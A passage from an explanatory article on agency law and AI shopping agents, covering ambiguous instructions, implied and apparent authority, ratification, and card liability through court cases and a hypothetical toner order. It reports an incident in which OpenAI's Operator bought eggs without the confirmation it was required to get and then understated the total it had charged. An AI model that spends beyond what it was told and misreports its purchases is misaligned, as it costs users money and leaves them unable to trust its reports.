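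The agent could have avoided this by asking for confirmation before committing, and Reid and colleagues add that the marketplace could provide a cooling-off period. Rereading the limit would also have worked here, because the company had recorded the change, but it would not help with a buyer who has changed their mind and told nobody. *SoK* (2026), a survey of payments between AI agents on blockchains, describes this as a general weakness of standing permissions, which can remain formally valid after the assumptions behind them have failed. For example, if a company raises an agent's limit to furnish a new office, the higher limit will still apply after the office is furnished.

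The last kind is *extras that come with the deal*. Patel's examples are a replacement household product whose terms turn the purchase into a recurring subscription, a nonrefundable fare, and a routine supply order whose terms newly limit the supplier's liability. A seller may also add insurance, faster shipping or an arbitration clause (an agreement to settle disputes privately instead of in court). The buyer didn't ask for any of these, but an agent may have to accept some of them to get the product, and may not recognise that others are optional.

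### The $31 eggs

Several of these gaps came up in a purchase of a dozen eggs in February 2025, which Geoffrey Fowler describes in The Washington Post's *I let ChatGPT’s new ‘agent’ manage my life* (2025). Fowler was testing Operator, an early AI agent from OpenAI that carried out tasks in its own web browser. He asked it to "find the cheapest set of a dozen eggs I can have delivered" and gave it his address. Operator needed his logins for grocery delivery services, and he provided them without thinking about the credit cards saved there.

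Operator found a $5.99 carton on a site called Mercato, which had a $20 minimum order. Fowler said it could add more eggs to check the final price. Operator moved on to Instacart instead, and Fowler left his computer. A few minutes later he got an alert from his credit card app, because Operator had bought a carton there.

The bill was $31.43. The eggs cost $13.19, and the other $18.24 was a $7.99 delivery fee, $4 in service fees, a $3 tip, a $3 priority fee and 25 cents for a bag. Operator did turn down an Instacart membership. It told Fowler about the purchase afterwards, but gave the total as $19.68.

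Fowler had told Operator to find eggs, and had let it add eggs to a cart to see what they would cost. He had not told it to buy them, and he had not set a maximum price or agreed to a tip or priority delivery. He also hadn't told it not to buy anything, but people don't usually add that when they ask somebody to look up a price.

"Cheapest" left a gap because it could mean the lowest price per dozen or the lowest total. To reach Mercato's $20 minimum with those eggs, Fowler would have needed four cartons, at $23.96 before delivery and other fees. The 48 eggs would have been much cheaper per dozen than Instacart's, but the total might have been higher or lower than $31.43. The instruction also didn't cover the tip or the priority fee, and it is hard to see how paying for priority serves someone who wants the cheapest option.

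The instructions left much less doubt about whether the agent could buy at all. Nothing in the address, the logins or the permission to fill a cart suggests that Fowler had given up the chance to see the total first, even if all three could be taken to point towards a purchase. OpenAI's own rules required Operator to get the user's confirmation before any purchase, and the company told Fowler that Operator had made a mistake. Riedl and Desai cite his article for their bird flu example, but the agent in that example has been told to buy, unlike Fowler's.

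### How product design fills the gaps

FBT Gibbons names five parts of a provider's design that can determine the details an instruction leaves open: ranking, substitution rules, spending thresholds, inferred preferences and escalation rules.

Ranking is the easiest to show with numbers. Suppose an agent has found three cartridges and scores each offer from 0 to 10 for price, speed and how familiar the seller is. It then adds up the scores, using percentage weights the provider chose. The figures are invented.

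| Offer | Price, speed, familiarity | Balanced weights (50/30/20) | Speed first (20/70/10) | Price first (80/10/10) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usual seller, arrives Thursday | 8, 4, 10 | 7.2 | 5.4 | 7.8 |
| New seller, arrives overnight | 4, 10, 2 | 5.4 | 8.0 | 4.4 |
| Online marketplace, arrives next week | 10, 2, 0 | 5.6 | 3.4 | 8.2 |

Each set of weights selects a different offer, and the manager's instruction is compatible with all three. With the speed-first weights, the agent places an order much like the one the manager disputed. A language model may never calculate such scores, but it makes the same trade-off when it picks an offer, even though nobody has written down the weights.

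Substitution rules are cruder. A provider might let the agent accept any cartridge of the same type within 20% of the usual price. If the usual one costs $70, an $80 substitute passes. If the limit excludes shipping, the substitute passes even with a $25 overnight charge, and the office pays 50% more than usual.

The agent buys without asking when an order is below a spending threshold. *SoK* notes that a series of payments can exceed what the user meant to allow even if each one is valid. Under a limit of $500 per order, an agent that overestimates how fast an office uses toner could place ten orders of $90 each and spend $900 without any single order coming near the limit.

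Agents also infer preferences from past purchases. FBT Gibbons gives the example of a system that treats an earlier shipping choice as a sign of urgency. A manager who once paid for overnight delivery before a big mailing might then pay for it on every later order. The inference is understandable, but the order history doesn't show why the manager chose overnight delivery.

Escalation rules determine when an agent stops and asks. OpenAI's *Introducing Operator* describes an agent that hands control back to the user when it gets stuck and needs help. A missing password stops the agent because it can't continue without one, but an unstated preference doesn't, because an agent with three available cartridges can simply pick one. Operator needed Fowler to log in before it could search, but it could then spend his money without his input. OpenAI's separate rule about confirming purchases should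 have made the agent ask first, but it failed. In its reply to Fowler, the company promised stricter confirmation requirements and better detection of ambiguous situations in which the agent should ask.

### Which gaps lead to disputes about authority?

A buyer disputes an agent's authority when they think it made a decision they never delegated. If the agent did the job but chose badly, the buyer is more likely to be disappointed than to dispute its authority. Which complaint tends to arise depends on the kind of gap in the instructions.

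| Kind of gap | What the buyer is likely to say | Usual result |
|---|---|---|
| Word with several meanings | "That's not the one I meant" | Disappointment |
| Missing feature | "I already have one of those" | Disappointment |
| Unstated limit | "I'd never have paid that much" | Authority dispute |
| Changed circumstance | "You should have checked with me" | Either |
| Conflicting instructions | "You ignored the part that mattered" | Authority dispute |
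| Stale instruction | "I'd already changed that" | Authority dispute |
| Extras | "I didn't sign up for this" | Authority dispute |

The examples suggest these tendencies, but there are too few documented purchases to say how often each occurs. Disputes over authority mostly arise when a gap leaves the buyer with an unexpected cost or obligation, or leads to a breach of a rule the buyer can point to. A changed circumstance may or may not lead to a dispute. The toner substitution did because it involved a new seller and an overnight charge. If the agent had bought a similar cartridge from the usual seller at the same price, the manager might have grumbled about the print quality and used it anyway.

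American Express plans to make a similar distinction. Under the terms in its *The next generation of commerce*, it would cover eligible charges when a registered agent's purchase deviates from an intent the cardholder has confirmed. It may refuse a claim if the intent was subjective or impossible to verify, such as "best" or "really nice". A cardholder who had confirmed a $70 maximum would have a good claim over a $105 order, and one who had asked for "the best toner" probably wouldn't. "The usual toner" is less clear, because American Express could check the office's past orders but might find more than one toner that fits. Kiplinger's *Who Pays When AI Orders Something You Don't Want?* reported in November 2026 that no other credit card provider offered protection against incorrect AI purchases.

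## What may an agent do when its instructions are silent or ambiguous?

Suppose a human assistant had received the office manager's message and placed the same toner order. Courts have been deciding disputes like this for more than two centuries, and their rules determine whether the manager or the assistant should bear the cost. Whether the office must pay the seller is a separate question.

### Acts the instruction doesn't mention

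Under § 2.02 of the Restatement, which Open Casebook reprints, an agent has actual authority to do what the principal's words and conduct designate or imply. The agent may also do whatever is "necessary or incidental to achieving the principal's objectives". The manager's message designates the purchase of the usual cartridge. It implies that the assistant may pay for it, and paying an ordinary delivery charge is incidental to the purchase.

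An agent's authority depends on how it reasonably understands the instruction and its purpose "when the agent determines how to act", so later events don't affect it. If the usual cartridge comes back into stock an hour after the order, the assistant has not exceeded its authority.

In an example from Open Casebook, someone who agrees to drive a package across the country may buy petrol on the principal's behalf. Open Casebook also adapts illustrations from the Restatement, in which Paul hires Adam to auction his hand-painted figurines. Adam may accept bids, although Paul never mentioned them, because nobody can hold an auction without accepting bids. Paul next hires Adam to buy first-edition gaming books, and Adam may sign a contract to purchase them. But the seller is Paul's enemy from junior high school, who has added a clause sending any claims over bullying at school to arbitration.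 Adam has no authority to agree to that clause, because no reasonable person would take an instruction to buy books as permission to give up a trial about something else.

Most arbitration clauses concern the goods themselves, and an agent's authority to buy the goods can then include authority to accept the clause. The American Law Institute's *11th Circuit Court of Appeals Cites Restatement 3rd of Agency* (2018) describes a case about homeowners who hired roofers to buy and install shingles. The manufacturer, Tamko, had printed its terms, including an arbitration clause, on the packaging, which the roofers opened. The court held that accepting those terms was incidental to buying shingles, so the homeowners had to arbitrate. It relied on the presumption, in a comment to § 2.02, that a principal who wants something done also wants the agent to "proceed in the usual and ordinary way".

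Tamko's clause differs from the one in the book contract because it covers disputes about shingles, which arise from buying them. By the same reasoning, an assistant who accepts a toner seller's standard terms on returns and faulty goods is probably acting within authority, even if the manager would have disliked those terms. A clause that commits the office to buying a cartridge every month is different, because it adds purchases that aren't necessary for buying the first cartridge.

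What counts as usual and ordinary depends partly on the principal's business. English courts in the 1860s held that a horse dealer's agent told to sell a horse privately could give the buyer a warranty, but that a servant given the same instruction by an owner outside the trade could not. Similarly, the message about toner gives an assistant more authority at a firm whose staff buy from any website that has what they need than at a firm with a single approved supplier.

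English courts also traditionally read a formal power of attorney strictly. In a 1902 case, a power to buy goods on credit and sign any bills needed for the business didn't allow the agent to borrow money. Courts read an informal instruction more generously, considering its purpose and the customs of the trade, so the manager's short message gives the assistant slightly more latitude.

All of this is implied authority, which is a form of actual authority. The FBT Gibbons article wrongly presents apparent authority as another form of actual authority, but an agent can have apparent authority without any actual authority.

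### Whose meaning counts?

The manager and the assistant may sincerely disagree about what the message meant. § 2.02 gives priority to any meaning that the agent knows the principal had in mind. If the assistant knows that the manager uses "the usual toner" to mean a cheap brand, the assistant must buy that brand, even though a stranger would expect the printer maker's own cartridge.

If the assistant knows of no such special meaning, the test is how a reasonable person in the assistant's position would have understood the message. That person takes account of the context, including facts of which the assistant has notice, and of the agent's *fiduciary duty* to act loyally for the principal's benefit. An assistant who honestly believes every order is urgent therefore can't rely on that belief if no sensible colleague would share it.

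The duty of loyalty matters when an instruction has two possible readings and one of them suits the agent. Suppose the assistant is going on leave on Thursday and pays for overnight delivery to finish the job first. An assistant thinking only of the office's interests would not have read the message as urgent because of the leave. If the new seller gives the assistant a gift card for the order, the American Law Institute's § 8.02 also applies. It forbids an agent to take a material benefit from a third party in connection with the principal's business, unless the principal has consented after proper disclosure.

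The agent's understanding of the principal's objectives must also be reasonable, and this requirement leaves the most room for argument. The manager may have wanted another of the same cartridge, any cartridge that works in the printer, or a way for the office to print tomorrow. The more broadly the objective is described, the more acts become incidental to it. If the aim was to be able to print tomorrow, the assistant could justify buying a new printer. Section 2.02 limits this by requiring that the agent's understanding fit what the principal said and what a reasonable person would infer from how the job came about. An assistant whose manager walked over holding an empty cartridge has better grounds for a broad reading than one who received a routine monthly reminder.

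### When the instruction has two meanings

The leading case on ambiguous instructions is *Ireland v Livingston*, which the House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, decided in 1872. Joseph Livingston had told a firm of commission agents, George Ireland and others, to buy and ship him 500 tons of sugar. He set a price limit covering sugar, freight and insurance, and said they could send 50 tons more or less if that helped them get a suitable vessel. They shipped about 400 tons.

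The order could mean that Livingston wanted a single cargo of 450 to 550 tons, in which case the agents had failed, or that they should ship what they could get within his price, up to roughly that amount. The court below had decided for Livingston, but the House of Lords reversed that decision and held that the agents had properly carried out the order.

Later courts drew a general rule from the case. If an instruction can fairly be read in two ways and the agent in good faith acts on one of them, the principal can't disown the act by saying they meant the other. The principal could have chosen clearer words, so it seems fairer to put the loss on the principal than on an agent who read the instruction sensibly.

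The rule covers quite loose language. In *Talge Mahogany Co v Yeager Manufacturing Co*, a company asked someone "to sit in and plug for us" at a creditors' meeting. The court called the phrase ambiguous and held that the jury could accept the meaning the agent had adopted in good faith. In an English case of 1851, a principal told an agent to sell coal at a price that would bring in 15 shillings a ton, net cash. The agent sold it at 15 shillings and sixpence with two months to pay. The court held that this fell within the instruction because the extra sixpence could fairly cover the cost of waiting.

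But not every loose-sounding instruction is ambiguous. In an 1830 case, an agent had undertaken to sell stock when its price was "at 85 or over". The court held that he had to sell as soon as the price reached 85, although the wording might seem to let him hold out for 90.

The rule can even turn a request for information into a purchase. In *Majeed v. Weiss et al* (1921), a case from Ceylon (now Sri Lanka), a London merchant telegraphed his local agent to get a coconut oil seller to renew an expired offer. The agent thought he was meant to accept the offer if the seller renewed it, and he accepted it. The court held the merchant to the contract.

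Geoffrey Fowler's AI agent bought eggs when he had asked it only to find some. A human assistant who did the same probably could not have relied on the coconut oil case. A merchant who asks for an expired offer to be renewed usually wants to accept it, whereas people often look up grocery prices without buying anything. An instruction to find eggs could fairly be read as an instruction to buy them only in an unusual context.

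It also matters who wrote the ambiguous words. In *Kinnear v. Powell*, decided by the Superior Court of the City of New York in 1893, the brokers wrote them. They were arranging a voyage for a London shipowner and cabled him terms that included the phrase "Bombay 25, sufficient cargo ballasting, Calcutta 21, half". The figures were freight rates in cents per case. The owner accepted, understanding that the ship would unload everything in Bombay, at the higher rate, except the 25,000 cases it needed as ballast to sail on to Calcutta. The brokers instead signed a contract that let the charterers unload as few as 25,000 cases in Bombay and take the rest to Calcutta at the lower rate. The owner claimed $2,655.24.

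The judges said the brokers would clearly have been safe if the owner had written the phrase. But the brokers had written it, and the owner argued that brokers who write ambiguous words must accept the reading that suits their principal. The court declined to apply that rule mechanically. It looked at the whole correspondence and decided for the brokers, but called the question close. An assistant is in a comparable position after writing "usual one's out, OK to get something similar quickly?" to a manager who replies "sure". The manager's "sure" is a manifestation, but the assistant chose the vague words "similar" and "quickly", so a court may be less willing to blame the manager for them.

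Even an instruction to get approval can be ambiguous. In the High Court of Australia's *International Paper Co. v. Spicer* (1906), a New York paper company had appointed sales agents in Sydney under a document that said all contracts "shall be submitted for approval". The company argued that the agents could only pass offers along. Chief Justice Griffith thought the clause could also mean that they could make provisional contracts, which would bind the company unless it rejected them. He sent the case back for a new trial without finally ruling on what the agents could do. A manager who writes "run any substitutes by me" creates the same problem, because the assistant could reasonably wonder whether to wait for an answer or just send the details along with the order.

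### Silence is not permission

Ambiguous instructions protect an agent only if the agent acts on a meaning that the words can bear. An example is *Kingston v. Kincaid et al*, which a federal court in Pennsylvania tried in 1806. Stephen Kingston, a Philadelphia merchant, had sent two ships to the Caribbean in the care of his brother Henry. Henry sent one of them, the *Eliza*, to a firm of merchants in Jamaica, with letters telling them to send it to Honduras for logwood and mahogany. In the last letter he added that if they could get a good paying cargo straight back to Philadelphia, Stephen would probably prefer that.

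They sent the ship to New York instead, with a cargo consigned to other people. They argued, plausibly, that the ship and her captain were unfit for the Honduras voyage, that the price of dyewood had fallen, and that it was too late in the season for Philadelphia.

Justice Bushrod Washington told the jury that an agent with discretion must use his best judgement for the employer's benefit. An agent given definite orders must either refuse the job or follow them strictly, and may use his own judgement only about how best to carry them out. If the orders are ambiguous, he said, the court interprets them against the person who gave them.

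The merchants could choose only between Honduras and Philadelphia. If one was impossible, that was a reason to choose the other. Even if they were right that the Honduras voyage would fail, Washington said, "the plaintiff was entitled to be the judge" of that. They also could not claim to have misunderstood, because their letter to Stephen Kingston that October described his wishes correctly. Under the modern Restatement, that letter would show that they knew what their principal meant, so they could not rely on another reading of his instructions.

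The *Eliza* also brought back a parcel of sugar that the merchants had bought on Kingston's account without being asked, and it sold at a loss. Nobody had told them not to buy sugar. Washington said that this didn't matter, because the merchants had to show that Kingston had ordered the purchase.

The toner assistant's authority for each act has to come from the message, its context, or what the job required. Its most natural defence is that the manager never ruled out new sellers or overnight delivery, but that alone does not show that it was authorised to use either.

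The rule in *Ireland v Livingston* doesn't help much here either. An assistant in an office with two printers could rely on it after buying the regular cartridge for the wrong printer. But a cartridge the office has never bought is not "the usual" one. People reorder things they have bought before, so the word "reorder" makes it hard to read "the usual printer toner" as any toner that fits the usual printer.

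### When the agent should ask

If an agent can see that an instruction has two meanings and can easily reach the principal, it is no longer very reasonable to choose one without asking. This follows from § 2.02, where the test is what a reasonable person with the agent's knowledge and duty of loyalty would do. Such a person would often send a quick message. Asking also preserves the control that makes somebody a principal. For this limit on the older rule, English lawyers usually cite the Court of Appeal's decision in *European Asian Bank A.G. v. Punjab and Sind Bank* (1983), a dispute between banks over a letter of credit, which is a bank's promise to pay a seller against specified documents.

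The limit matters more now than it did when judges first developed the ambiguity rule, because an assistant buying toner can get an answer in a minute. The merchants in Jamaica had to write to Philadelphia by ship, and Stephen Kingston learned what they had done too late to stop them. Even in 1906, counsel in the Australian paper case argued that no buyer should have to wait several months to hear from New York whether a contract was approved.

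How far the duty goes is less certain. In a second dispute in *Majeed v. Weiss*, over a shipment of bristle fibre, the court upheld an expensive decision by an agent who could have asked and did not. The same London merchant, Samuel Weiss, had bought 90 tons of fibre, but it sat in Ceylon for months because wartime shipping space was scarce. In June 1916 he telegraphed his agent, Gordon Bonas, to "arrange fibre first". Bonas found a roundabout route through Madras. The seller put the extra freight at £378 and wanted Weiss to pay it, and Bonas promised that Weiss would.

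Bonas cabled London twice that week about the shipment, but the Chief Justice found that he did not mention the extra freight until August. The judge still held that an instruction to arrange the shipment gave Bonas authority "to make any reasonable arrangement", including that promise. The sums help to explain why the promise looked reasonable. Fibre prices had risen by at least £10 a ton since Weiss agreed the purchase, so failing to deliver 90 tons could cost Weiss £900 or more. He paid his own buyers £900 when the deal fell through.

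An agent's failure to ask for clarification doesn't automatically make a decision unauthorised. A court weighs it with the other facts, and gives it more weight when the ambiguity was obvious and the agent could have got an answer quickly, and less when the principal made the goal clear and left the means to the agent.

An agent has no general duty to check whether a clear instruction is wise. In the UK Supreme Court's *Philipp (Respondent) v Barclays Bank UK PLC (Appellant)* (2023), criminals had tricked a couple into sending £700,000 to accounts in the United Arab Emirates, and Mrs Philipp argued that her bank should not have carried out her instructions. Clifford Chance's *Philipp v Barclays* (2023) explains that the duty she relied on had traditionally applied when an agent instructed the bank on a customer's behalf, and that the court refused to extend it to her. As the court restated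 the duty, a bank that has reason for doubt must check that the order is a valid order of the customer. Similarly, the toner assistant doesn't have to ask whether the office prints too much, but if it gets an odd request for $4,000 of gift cards from the manager's email account, it would be sensible to check that the manager sent it.

Some trades try to avoid the problem by requiring better instructions. The banking rules that governed many letters of credit in the 1990s required instructions for issuing one to be "complete and precise". *Unclear or Ambiguous Instructions in the World of Documentary Credits*, a note in *Lloyd's Maritime and Commercial Law Quarterly*, covers a case in which the instructions apparently fell short of that standard. If professional bankers can't always meet it with hundreds of thousands of pounds at stake, an office manager is unlikely to meet it when ordering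 toner.

### When circumstances change

Authority can also end before the agent uses it. Under § 3.09 of the Restatement, as excerpted by the American Law Institute, it ends when something happens from which the agent should reasonably conclude that the principal would no longer agree to the act, even if nobody has cancelled the instruction. If the assistant sees a technician replacing the printer with a different model, it no longer has authority to buy cartridges for the old one. The same may be true if the price of the usual cartridge has risen from $70 to $210.

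Section 3.09 only takes authority away, so the stock-out did not in itself authorise the assistant to buy something else. It left the assistant unable to carry out the order as written. Any authority to buy a substitute has to come from § 2.02, either because the manager's message implied it or because the purchase was incidental to the message's purpose.

A principal can also withdraw authority directly, but under § 3.10 the withdrawal takes effect only when the agent has notice of it. A manager who silently changes their mind about the toner has therefore not withdrawn the agent's authority. Similarly, in the earlier server hardware example, a buyer who closed a deal at $15,000 without knowing that the company had cut the limit from $20,000 to $10,000 would still have had actual authority, at least if the buyer was human. The result might be different if the company had told its buyers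 to check the limit before every deal, because a court could then find that the buyer had reason to know of the cut.

### The toner order, judged between manager and assistant

Under Justice Washington's distinction between an order and the way of carrying it out, the substitute is the hardest part of the purchase to defend, because the manager ordered a particular product. The seller and the delivery speed look more like ways of getting it, and an agent normally has some freedom over those. But they also cost money or carry risk, so they aren't purely matters of method.

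| Disputed part | Assistant's best argument | Manager's best argument | Fact that could decide it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Substitute cartridge | The purpose was to keep the office printing, and this cartridge does that | "Reorder" and "usual" both point to one product, and the assistant bought another | The manager has accepted substitutes before without complaint |
| New seller | The message named no seller, and choosing one is part of placing an order | The office's ordinary way of buying is through its regular supplier | The assistant knew of an approved-supplier list |
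| Overnight charge | Delivery is incidental to buying, and the office was about to run out | Nothing in the message suggested that speed was worth a premium | The assistant knew how much toner was left |

The bristle fibre case is the assistant's best precedent for the overnight charge, because Bonas also agreed to pay extra to get goods moving. But Weiss's buyers had been pressing him for the goods, and his telegram told Bonas to deal with the fibre before anything else. The manager had not said the order was urgent. If the assistant knew that the printer was already flashing a warning and that a large mailing had to go out the next morning, the two cases would look much more alike.

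Two reasonable judges could still disagree on the same evidence. A judge who thinks the objective was to avoid running out will see an assistant who conscientiously dealt with a stock-out by finding a cartridge that fitted and getting it there in time. A judge who thinks the manager wanted one more of the same thing will see the assistant as closer to the merchants in Jamaica, who couldn't follow their instructions and so did something else that seemed sensible.

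The second judge has the stronger case on the facts given, mainly because asking would have been easy. Nothing suggests that the manager was out of reach. If the manager had been on a long flight and the office had been down to its last few pages, buying a modestly priced substitute would have been much easier to justify, and the overnight charge probably would have been too.

The three parts also depend on one another. The assistant went to the new seller and paid for overnight delivery to get the substitute. If the assistant had no authority to buy the substitute, a respectable seller and a fair delivery charge don't help much. If the assistant did have that authority, a judge could still accept the cartridge and reject the overnight charge, which the assistant could have left off the order.

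### What an agent owes for going too far

Section 8.09 of the American Law Institute's text requires an agent to act only within the scope of actual authority and, as a separate duty, to obey the principal's lawful instructions. An assistant who buys a substitute after reading "no substitutes without asking me" breaches both duties. If the instruction was only "reorder the usual", buying a substitute breaches at most the first, because the principal gave no instruction about substitutes.

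An agent who breaches either duty must generally compensate the principal for any loss that results. In *Kingston v. Kincaid*, Justice Washington left the jury to decide what damage, "if any", the voyage to New York had done, while the merchants bore the entire loss on the unordered sugar. Kingston had at first written only that he regretted the shipment and did not refuse it until four days later, but Washington thought he was entitled to a few days to decide.

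In the earlier example, the usual cartridge cost $70 and the substitute cost $105, including $25 for overnight delivery. If only the overnight charge was unauthorised, the assistant owes at most $25, less whatever ordinary delivery would have cost. If the substitute was unauthorised too, the manager could refuse it, as with Kingston's sugar, and leave the assistant with the whole $105 and a cartridge to return or resell. If the office uses the cartridge and it works as well as the usual one, the loss is about $35. If overnight delivery saved the office from paying a print shop $60 for the next morning's mailing, the extra spending may have caused no loss, even if it was unauthorised.

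Few employers would sue an assistant over sums like these. But if the assistant had paid with a personal card, the same argument would probably come up when the manager had to decide how much of the $105 to reimburse.

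## When must the buyer pay for a purchase the agent was not authorised to make?

Suppose the office manager is right that the assistant had no actual authority to buy the substitute cartridge. The manager may have a claim against the assistant, but the seller has shipped the goods and wants its $105. Agency law gives the seller four possible arguments against the office. The seller can argue that it reasonably believed the assistant was authorised, that the office carelessly allowed that belief, that the assistant was buying for the office without saying so, or that the manager accepted the purchase afterwards.

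If none of these arguments works, the office has no contract with the seller, and the seller can sue the assistant instead. Under § 6.10 of the Restatement, a person who claims to contract for somebody else implicitly promises that they have the power to do so, and owes damages if they don't.

### What the seller could reasonably believe

Under § 2.03, an agent has apparent authority only if the seller reasonably believes the agent is authorised and that belief is traceable to the principal. The principal doesn't have to speak to the seller directly. It can be enough to give the agent a job title or a login to the company account, or to pay for the agent's earlier orders without complaint.

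If the assistant had bought the substitute from the office's regular supplier, which had filled the assistant's orders for years, the office would almost certainly have to pay. That would be true even if the manager had written "no substitutes without asking me", because the supplier never saw the message. The new seller has a weaker case because it has only an order, an office address and a valid company card as evidence of the assistant's authority. The office did provide the card, so the seller's belief is partly based on something the office did. But the assistant's assurance that "my manager lets me buy whatever we need" doesn't help the seller, because agents can't create apparent authority by claiming to have it.

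Courts put this risk on the principal for practical reasons. The manager chose the assistant, wrote the instruction, and could have warned the seller or kept the card. The seller could not read a private message between them. If sellers bore the risk, they would have to phone the manager before filling each order, and the office would lose much of the benefit of having an assistant.

Sometimes, though, it is the seller who can easily prevent the loss, and the word "reasonably" in § 2.03 covers those cases. A supplier that knows orders over $100 need the manager's signature can't enforce a $105 order without one. A seller should also hesitate if an assistant at a small office orders 400 cartridges or asks for delivery to a home address. The agent's position matters too, since people expect an office assistant to buy toner, but few would expect one to sign a five-year lease on a photocopier.

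### Careless principals and hidden ones

Under § 2.05, a person who never indicated that somebody was their agent can still be liable to a seller by estoppel. They must have intentionally or carelessly caused the seller to believe that the person was their agent, or have known of the belief and failed to take reasonable steps to correct it. The seller must also have justifiably relied on the belief and lost something as a result.

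If a former employee keeps ordering toner in the office's name, and the manager sees the confirmation emails but does nothing, a seller that ships the toner can hold the office liable by estoppel. If the manager objects before the seller has shipped anything or turned away another customer, the seller probably can't. Apparent authority can apply even if the seller has done neither. It also creates a contract that both sides can enforce, whereas estoppel only protects the seller.

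Neither rule works well when the seller doesn't know a principal exists. The classic example is *Watteau v Fenwick*, an English case of 1893. A man named Humble sold his beerhouse to a firm of brewers and stayed on as manager, with his own name still over the door. The brewers told him to buy only bottled ales and mineral waters, and said they would supply everything else. He bought cigars and Bovril on credit from a supplier who thought Humble owned the place. When the supplier found out about the brewers and sued them, the court made them pay, because a beerhouse manager would usually have authority to buy such things.

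Section 2.06 of the Restatement reaches a similar result. An undisclosed principal can't rely on secret instructions that give the agent less authority than a seller would reasonably have expected had it known about the principal. If the assistant orders toner in their own name and never mentions the office, the office may have to pay despite its private rule against new sellers. Many critics of *Watteau* point out that the supplier had trusted only Humble, yet could collect from the brewery. The best defence of the rule is probably that a business shouldn't be able to avoid its ordinary debts by hiding behind its manager.

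### Keeping the goods

A principal can also ratify a purchase through conduct that justifies a reasonable assumption that the principal consents (§ 4.01). For example, the manager ratifies the purchase by putting the cartridge in the printer after reading an invoice that shows the new seller and the overnight charge.

If a colleague installs the cartridge before anyone has read the invoice, the office has not ratified the order, because nobody knew the important facts. The office may still have to pay for what it used, because § 2.07 lets a seller recover a benefit that the principal would otherwise keep unfairly. The amount owed might be the value of the cartridge without the overnight premium.

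Under § 4.07, a buyer must ratify the whole transaction or none of it. A manager who knowingly keeps the cartridge therefore accepts the $25 delivery charge too. A judge dividing the cost between the manager and the assistant could treat the two items separately, but the manager cannot separate them when dealing with the seller.

Ratification normally also frees the agent from liability. Section 4.02 makes an exception when the principal ratifies to avoid a loss. If the seller refuses returns and the manager uses the cartridge only to avoid wasting the money, the manager can still ask the assistant to make up the difference.

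Silence is harder to interpret. Stephen Kingston's delay of a few days over the unordered sugar didn't count against him. An office that leaves the unopened box in a cupboard for two months without saying anything is in a worse position, because an office that objected would normally have sent it back.

### When the purchase is on a card

If the office paid by card, the seller usually has its money already, so the dispute is about what the office owes the *issuer*, the bank or other company that provided the card. In the United States, the Truth in Lending Act limits a credit cardholder's liability for "unauthorized use" to $50. The cardholder owes nothing for unauthorised charges made after they report the problem to the issuer.

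The Act takes its definition of unauthorised use from agency law. The D.C. Circuit (2004), the federal appeals court in Washington, explained in *DBI Architects, P.C. v. American Express Travel-Related Services Co., Inc* that, under this definition, a use is unauthorised only if the user had no "actual, implied, or apparent authority" for it and the cardholder received no benefit from it. An office that uses the disputed printer cartridge could therefore lose because it benefited from the purchase, even if the assistant had no authority of any kind.

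The US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) publishes official interpretations of Regulation Z, which implements the Act. According to one of these, *Comment for 1026.12*, the cap protects businesses as well as consumers, so it covers the company card in the toner dispute. But an issuer can agree on higher liability with an organisation that has ten or more employee cards.

### Martin v. American Express

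In April 1975 Robert Martin gave his American Express card to E. L. McBride, a business associate he didn't know very well, for use in a joint venture. Martin said he had told McBride to charge no more than $500 and had written to American Express beforehand, asking it not to let the total on his account exceed $1,000. In June he received a statement for about $5,300. McBride returned the card and soon disappeared.

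Martin denied signing for the charges and refused to pay, so American Express sued him. In *Martin v. American Express, Inc* (1978), the Alabama Court of Civil Appeals held him liable for all the charges. If the court had treated the spending above $500 as unauthorised, he would have owed at most the $500 he had allowed plus the $50 cap, or $550.

Martin relied on agency law, under which a principal may generally assume that an agent will stay within the limits set. Judge Bradley replied that the statute was clear and that he did not see how common law agency principles applied to it. McBride had Martin's permission to use the card, and his authority, "if not actual, remained apparent" even after he went past $500.

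The letter didn't help Martin, because the judge knew of no law, contract or trade custom that required an issuer to enforce a customer's own spending cap. He thought Congress had written the $50 limit for lost and stolen cards. He also worried that a dishonest cardholder could let friends run up hundreds of dollars in charges and then owe only $50, though he added that Martin seemed to be a victim of his own generosity.

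This reasoning is weak because apparent authority is itself a principle of agency law, and a court can't find it without considering what the merchants saw and believed. The opinion doesn't describe any of the merchants, what McBride bought or how he signed. If he signed as Martin, the merchants probably took him for Martin and had no belief about an agent. The statute also refers to authority "for such use", which suggests that a court should look at the particular charge. The judge inferred from McBride's permission to use the card that he had authority for every charge he made with it, which was the very point Martin disputed.

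### A better route to the same result

The Second Circuit, the federal appeals court in New York, gave a fuller explanation in *Towers World Airways Inc. v. PHH Aviation Systems Inc* (1991). Towers leased a corporate jet and had a credit card to buy fuel for it. Towers let the jet's chief pilot, Fred Schley, use the card for flights by its executives. He also charged $89,025 of fuel for charter flights that carried other customers.

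Towers said that it had told Schley to buy fuel only for its own use of the plane. Schley testified otherwise, and the judges couldn't settle the conflict without a trial. They didn't need to, because they held that agency law governs whenever a cardholder has voluntarily handed over a card. They found that Schley had apparent authority, based on what the fuel sellers could see. Airlines and other operators customarily gave such cards to pilots. This one carried the jet's registration number, and Schley had used it before to fuel the same plane. The permitted flights differed from the others only in who the passengers were, which a fuel seller had no reason to check.

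The Second Circuit left open whether lending a card for one purpose always creates apparent authority for others. In the toner order, the seller sees a company card buying office goods for an office address, much as the fuel sellers saw a jet's own card buying jet fuel. If the assistant had used the card for a holiday in Florida, the office could argue that nothing it had done made that purchase look authorised, though that argument would probably fail under *Martin*.

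### Does it help to warn the card issuer?

Martin's letter raises a separate problem. A cardholder can't warn every shop in the country, but can easily warn the issuer.

In *Walker Bank & Trust Co. v. Jones* (1983), the Utah Supreme Court held two women liable for their husbands' card charges, by three votes to two, although both had warned the bank. Betty Jones wrote in November 1977 that she would no longer pay for her husband's charges. The bank revoked the accounts and asked for the cards, but the couple kept both and went on using them until March, when the balance was $2,685.70. Gloria Harlan sent a similar letter after separating from her husband, and further charges appeared. The cards bore the husbands' own names and signatures, so the husbands still appeared to merchants to be authorised users after the women wrote to the bank.

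Justice Durham's dissent seems to me the better reading of agency law. The bank was the party trying to collect, and it knew that the husbands' authority had ended, so they could hardly have had apparent authority as far as the bank was concerned. The bank could also have refused further charges and issued the wives new account numbers. Durham thought it unrealistic to expect a wife to retrieve a card from an estranged husband.

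The judges in *Towers* sided with the majority on the effect of notice, because an issuer can't pass on each customer's private limits to thousands of merchants. But they suggested that a cardholder who has tried and failed to get a card back from an estranged spouse could probably treat it as stolen.

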